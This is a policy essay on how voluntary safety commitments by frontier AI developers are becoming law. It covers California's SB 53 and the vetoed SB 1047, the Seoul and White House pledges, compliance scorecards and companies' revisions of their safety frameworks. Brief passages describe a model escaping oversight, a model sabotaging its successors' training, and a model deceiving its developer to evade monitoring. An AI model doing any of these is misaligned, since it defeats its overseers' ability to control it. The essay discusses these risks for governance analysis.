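# Turning voluntary controls on frontier AI development into law

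## What is being controlled, and how a promise becomes law

In a series of public promises since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have told governments they will test the models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, let outsiders check the work, and hold back any model that is too dangerous. These commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law obliges a company to make or keep them. Codification turns such a promise, or the practice behind it, into law and gives someone the power to enforce it. California did this in September 2025 with a statute known as SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares these laws. The European Union arrived at binding rules in a different way, while the US federal government still relies mostly on agreement with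 the companies.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The same model may write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators have mostly used training compute instead. This is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, which is itself hard to count. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that, among developers who train such models, only "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25, a tenth of California's threshold, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta make this comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study of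 nine sets of rules and proposals published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The US laws focus narrowly on catastrophic risk, which recent laws and bills define roughly as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Earlier bills set the figure at 100 deaths; California's legislators cut it to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and other states copied them. The legislators had in mind incidents such as an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped to make, a cyberattack that a model carries out with little human direction, and a loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's oversight. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that this scale of harm is consistent with the most severe tier in China's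 plan for natural disasters. European rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

### Where a control can bite

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model and can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea of company safety frameworks, makes this point in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Because a thief could use the model without its safeguards, nearly every proposal addresses the security of the weights.

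Controls can start during training. The developer can pause at intervals to run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, and use the results to decide whether to continue training. Under the EU's code of practice, developers set "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, based on factors such as training compute, the stage of development and who has access.

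A company's own staff usually work with a new model before the public does, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover this period of internal use. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI stress in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. One danger they describe is sabotage, where a model with wide access to a company's systems tampers with the training of its successors.

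How much control a developer has after releasing a model depends on whether it publishes the weights. If it keeps them on its own servers, it can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, choose its customers and withdraw the model later. Publishing the weights gives up all of these controls, so any conditions have to apply before release. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, limited access to its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. As CSIS observes, no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have decided otherwise.

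After release, the main control is incident reporting. California usually requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Outside audits and a power to halt can apply at any stage. An audit may check whether a developer follows its own safety plan or whether the plan is good enough. The difference matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak plan. A power to halt lets someone order a stop to training, use or release, and legislators have largely dropped it. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a shutdown provision, but CSIS found none in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

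### The safety framework and its "if-then" form

Companies put most of these controls into safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. Anthropic published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

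The core of a framework is a conditional promise. For example, a developer might write that if its model, working alone, breaks into more than half of a set of practice networks built to resemble a hospital's, then only vetted security firms may use it and its weights must stay on machines with no internet connection. The developer would also promise not to release the model until both safeguards are in place. Without that commitment, the developer has only described a goal, and nothing happens if it falls short.

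Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons. The trigger is a model that could coach a malicious person until they had a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Once a model reaches the trigger, its developer must make sure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Because nobody can run that experiment for real, developers give the model easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and can leave a margin by acting when it comes near the trigger. Karnofsky also sees a political advantage in this form of commitment, because people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

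Frameworks differ most in what they require once a model reaches a given risk tier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve of them. OpenAI's framework halts development at the highest tier until safeguards meet a set standard. Meta's rules out releasing a model at one tier and stops development at a higher one. Nvidia's requires an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, to approve a detailed risk assessment at the top tier. Frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A statute that requires every company to follow its own framework therefore imposes quite different obligations on different companies.

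### Four routes from promise to statute

The lightest route is to require developers to publish a framework and follow it. California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a version of this, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The developer still writes the framework, but can be penalized for departing from it. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory obligations, while the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as voluntary. A company can therefore limit its binding framework to minimum commitments and put more ambitious ones in a document it is free to rewrite.

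A legislature can instead enact a general duty and leave the detail to a code or a technical standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models, in broad terms, to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. A code of practice gives the details. Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how industry plays a large part in writing such codes and standards. The law also comes to depend on when they are finished. Late technical standards were a key reason the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

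Under a third design, government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. This puts a judgement about quality into the law without requiring the state to employ all the experts, but the outcome then depends on how strictly government polices the licence-holders. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of this design, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress included it in June 2026.

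Finally, the state can test models itself and keep the power to stop one. The United States does much of this testing without a statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, examines models before release by agreement with five developers, and an executive order of June 2026 left participation voluntary. But that same month, the government used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, which shows that officials can find the power to stop a model in law written for other purposes. In China, measures from 2023 require providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. However, Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, with less attention to catastrophe.

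### The case for starting with promises

The argument for voluntary steps is that when the first frameworks appeared, nobody had much experience of testing a model for dangerous abilities or knew which safeguards would work. Karnofsky proposed letting companies try different methods, turning the ones that worked into industry standards with outside audits, and then basing regulation on what had proved practical, perhaps two years or so later. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, similarly argued for releasing risk practices early and improving them in use. Voluntary commitments also let companies pursue goals other than legal compliance, a benefit that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists before scoring how far companies kept their commitments.

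Events did not follow Karnofsky's sequence. California passed a law a year after his essay, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found no standardised external audits.

Trials do show how hard a commitment is to keep, though. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its framework, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is his account of what went wrong with the old one. Making models resist users who try to trick them into giving weapons advice proved achievable, but it took work from many departments and annoyed customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. The old text was also widely read as requiring protection of model weights against state-backed thieves once models reached certain abilities, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time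 short of a pause or something close to one. Because a finding that a model had crossed the line would have triggered that pause, he felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that it had not. His account deserves some suspicion, since he is an insider defending a change that loosened his employer's obligations. Still, a legislature that had copied the 2023 text into law would have created the same incentive to find that models had not crossed the line, and added penalties.

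In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), the policy writer Peter Wildeford observes that promises can acquire legal force through the courts before any legislature acts. In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look at what similar companies do. Once a safety practice is common in an industry and experts endorse it, a company that skips it is easier to sue, even if the practice is not universal. But negligence law helps only after someone has suffered harm, and a company whose competitors are equally lax can cite industry custom in its own defence.

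Wildeford also cites aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later formed the basis of federal rules. He doubts the comparison will hold, because aviation had decades to learn from its accidents and an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance.

### The objection, and how well the reply holds up

Promises may delay law, and when law does come, they may limit it to what companies already do. Karnofsky himself warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that governments might hold off from regulating or might simply enshrine company policies. He disclosed in the same post that he is married to Anthropic's president. Evidence for both risks has grown since then. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the United States was to stay with self-regulation after six developers signed a set of safety commitments at the White House in September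 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* finds that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where stricter bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice passed. New York's legislators removed a clause that would have barred developers from deploying models whose risk was too high.

This matters more because the companies' practice is not a neutral starting point. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the voluntary regime for letting laboratories design the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the result on their own. In its February 2026 framework, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

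Karnofsky replied in 2023 that industry rules would serve as a minimum. Legislators would go beyond them if the public wanted more, and otherwise a company's conditional promise to stop was still better than nothing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also worked on the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that company policies are no substitute for regulation but make it easier to write, because they give legislators existing practice to point to. He added that he would have had serious reservations about such policies if he had thought they made regulation harder to write.

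Even a law that copies existing practice can bind companies that never volunteered, which promises cannot do. *Beyond Training* (2026) emphasises that an industry body has no authority over a company that declines to join. According to Lawfare, SB 53 turns what Anthropic and a few others did by choice into a duty for companies such as xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

So the law does set a minimum, but it has not yet gone well beyond it as hoped. Karnofsky concedes in his 2026 account that the requirement to have a framework has become law, while ambitious safeguards and conditional pauses have not come close, because legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do. It is harder to tell whether the companies' promises caused this shortfall, because nobody can observe how legislators would have acted without them. SB 1047 went further and was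 vetoed, which suggests that political will was lacking in any case.

Whatever route a government takes, how much of a promise has become law depends on what the developer must do, what standard it is judged by, and who checks. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, so it is judged by a standard it wrote itself. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, finds no systematic procedure for checking compliance, only press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

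## The pledges of 2023 and 2024, and how far companies kept them

Before any US state passed such a law, the companies made governments two main sets of promises about frontier models, one at the White House in July 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set provided for inspectors or penalties. Researchers have since used public documents to judge how well the companies kept these promises, and several companies have loosened some of the most demanding parts of them.

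### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to accept. The companies would put each major new model through red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They would pay particular attention to help with weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. They would restrict access to the weights of unreleased models to staff whose jobs required it, and run programmes to detect threats from insiders. The other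 two commitments, to research social harms and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, are looser.

None of the eight pledges obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model without having to report on it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House described the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

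In Seoul, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each framework would set thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. In AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

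The rest of the text gives companies more discretion. Each one sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold information if publishing it would expose commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. But the promise to stop has no exception for what competitors do.

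Some who welcomed the Seoul text already saw it as a draft for legislation. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, is the most thorough check on the 2023 promises. The researchers used the original wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they applied to all sixteen signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024). A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored each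 of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect things the companies would have done anyway, and the study's method cannot separate these out.

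Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the other two companies that scored above zero can have met only one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17 percent.

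A zero does not prove that a company's security is weak. Describing defences in detail can help an attacker, and apart from the reports on new models, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they were complying. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. The second-lowest average was 34.4 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker excuse there, because a reward can encourage reports only if outsiders know about it.

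Some of the high scores also mean less than they seem to. Labelling of AI-generated sound and images averaged 92.2 percent, but half the companies made no such models, and most of those received the points automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to their models.

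The difficulty of scoring the pledges shows why a law would need more precise wording. The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6 percent of the combinations, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta earned that point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had to invent a test for this promise, and a court asked to enforce the same words would have to do so too.

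### Rating the safety frameworks

The main promise from Seoul was to publish a safety framework, and it is easy to check which companies kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that did, including Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. It also lists six signatories that did not, including Zhipu and the French developer Mistral.

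The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, measures them and responds to them, and who inside the company is responsible. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

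Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025 assessment) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
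| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies rank the companies in a similar order but give very different scores, because they use different standards. The White House study gave a point for any reasonable step towards what a company had promised. SaferAI compared the frameworks with the standards expected in industries with decades of safety practice, a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues themselves call aspirational. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 percent.

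The low scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed. None reached 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because most companies described research they hoped to do. No company scored above 50 percent on having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short, which is close to the core of the Seoul promise, and eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI, one of the four with the top score, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

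These ratings are based on documents, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company may do more in private than it publishes. It may also ignore what it wrote, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report after committing to share its test results. A company can also earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Independent audits could tell these cases apart, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no standardised ones, so how well the frameworks work in practice remains largely unknown.

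### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known test of the promises on reporting came on 25 March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free. The campaign group PauseAI considers it arguably the most capable model released by then. Google published no model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Its head of product for Gemini said in early April that the company regarded the release as "experimental". Google also said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

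Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month after releasing the model. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston said the card might be late and lacking in detail because Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, or because it had a new policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users.

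In August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the company's reply that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers such as the UK's AISI checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after releasing it, according to the forum post *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

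Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on the provision. The text requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. It sets no date for publishing the results and calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google's position is weaker on the duty to explain how governments take part in testing, because for months it would not tell journalists whether AISI had been involved. A statute could settle most of this dispute in advance by setting a deadline for the report and specifying whether an "experimental" public release counts as a release.

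### Companies rewrite their frameworks

Companies also departed from their pledges by revising their own frameworks, and several of the revisions concern competitors. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and observe that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

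OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework, in September 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Under such clauses, however, each company's standard depends on the others', so a lapse by one gives the rest grounds to lower theirs.

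Google's revision also made its text harder to check. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the new one refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The new version also replaces the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". OpenAI's first framework promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but its current one does not. xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

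Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by Google and xAI. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practices, or may have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. Unless a company publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it had one of these reasons or was backing away from its commitments.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause and published its reasons. It mainly argued that pausing is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic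 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone.

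The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public risk report every three to six months. It also keeps a narrower promise to delay development, which applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

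The argument that stopping alone does not help has force if the companies that carry on are more careless than the one that stops, and if a company at the frontier can make the others safer. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing both. Its competitors can make the same argument about Anthropic, and if they all accept it, nobody stops, even when all of them would prefer a general halt. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real and that admitting it is better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. They add that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should be pressing harder for regulation than it is.

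The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic made in Seoul. It met the requirement to explain a new approach publicly, but it had told two governments that it would not develop or deploy a model whose severe risks it could not bring below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did.

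### What the record offers a legislator

The case for starting with promises was that companies would experiment and legislators would then copy what worked. Something like this happened with the framework itself. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and others like it helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. The trial also exposed faults that drafters can fix, such as duties with no deadline and terms that careful readers interpret differently.

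A legislature could require much more than the typical company offers by using only provisions already in companies' frameworks. A company that took the best existing provision on each of SaferAI's 65 criteria would score 54 percent, three times the median. However, 16 of the best provisions come from companies outside the five leading developers, and those companies may find it easy to promise a great deal because they face less pressure to act on it.

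Legislators have learned much less from the promise to stop. Anthropic withdrew its version before reaching the capability levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep, so there is little evidence about what a developer would lose by halting or what should trigger a halt. Legislators did learn that a company would not bind itself alone for fear of being overtaken by competitors. A law that covered every developer in a country would reduce that fear, but developers abroad could still overtake them. The White House nevertheless relied on promises again in its September 2026 accord.

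The frameworks are also difficult to use as they stand. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts are better suited to helping a company learn than to letting outsiders hold it to account. While a company is still learning, it needs to revise its plans, and loose wording does little harm. But once a law penalises a company for departing from its own framework, every firm commitment becomes a legal risk, and the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". Legislators can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, including who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what must happen if it has.

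## State laws that made safety frameworks compulsory

California's legislature first tried to write its own safety duties instead of adopting the companies' own. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have copied most of that law's structure.

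### SB 1047 and the veto

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Its duties began before training, when a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). A shutdown meant halting the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

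The bill would have required developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year. Developers would also have sent their safety plans to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

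Courts apply the "reasonable care" standard, so a developer could have followed its own plan exactly and still lost a lawsuit because the plan was careless.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message (California Governor's office, 2024), he noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone relied on the model for critical decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

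Newsom's objection that SB 1047 regulated models by size fits poorly with his later decision to sign SB 53. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with high revenue, so it also leaves out small, dangerous models. But SB 53 dropped the duty to prevent harm, and a defender of the veto could answer that coverage errors matter less in a disclosure law, because a company covered unnecessarily has to publish documents rather than hold back a product.

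### From the California Report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

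The report based its recommendations on the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do. It cited the tobacco industry, which held evidence of harm for years while the public argued without it. The report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside experts check the companies' claims.

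SB 53 was a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until 9 July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener's office announced amendments that drew on the report in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then added capability thresholds. Developers would have had to disclose when a model crossed one and document what they did in response. To spare start-ups, the committee also limited the duties to developers with annual revenue of at least $100 million.

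Legislators weakened the bill over the summer. According to the committee's September analysis, they raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped outside audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to write more detailed rules. Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The bill kept the report's recommendations on disclosure but lost its main means of verification. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

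### What SB 53 requires

A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training a model above the 10^26 threshold. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025). A start-up with billions in investment but few sales is therefore exempt from most of the duties, however capable its model is.

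Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must address. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and handles the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The other topics are recognised standards, incident response, internal governance, and the criteria for updating the framework.

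The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but does not prescribe an approach. A company could cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees a need. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers "explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks".

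A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the nature of what they removed.

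Developers must publish the report by the time they release a model, so they can no longer put it into general use and publish the safety results a month later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release under the statute. A company might try to use that exception by calling a free public launch "experimental", though it would be hard to argue that millions of ordinary users were mainly evaluating the model.

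Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their staff use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The provision, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, keeps the summaries confidential.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. The 15-day deadline runs from the day they discover it, while the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger requires them to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

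- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

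The codified text at Counsel Stack lets the emergency office designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rules instead.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on a product team who finds evidence of danger is not covered and must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of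 illegal conduct. Since SB 53 makes few dangerous practices illegal, this leaves a gap in protection for employees who report dangerous but legal practices.

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on developers. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they miss a required publication or incident report, make a prohibited false statement, or fail to follow their own framework. For the smallest large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Hirst and Hossain, of the law firm Jenner & Block, report that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

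### An example: weakening a framework before a release

Suppose a large developer has promised in its framework that an outside laboratory will test the safeguards on any model that can break into corporate networks unaided. The developer then finds that its newest model can do this. The outside test would take two months, and a competitor is about to release a similar product.

Suppose a company amends its framework on 1 April, replacing an outside test of its safeguards with a review by its own staff. The staff approve the safeguards, and the company releases the model on 10 April. SB 53 allows this, but the company must publish the amended framework and a justification within 30 days. The justification can be that competitors do not run such tests either, and no official has the power to reject it. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026.

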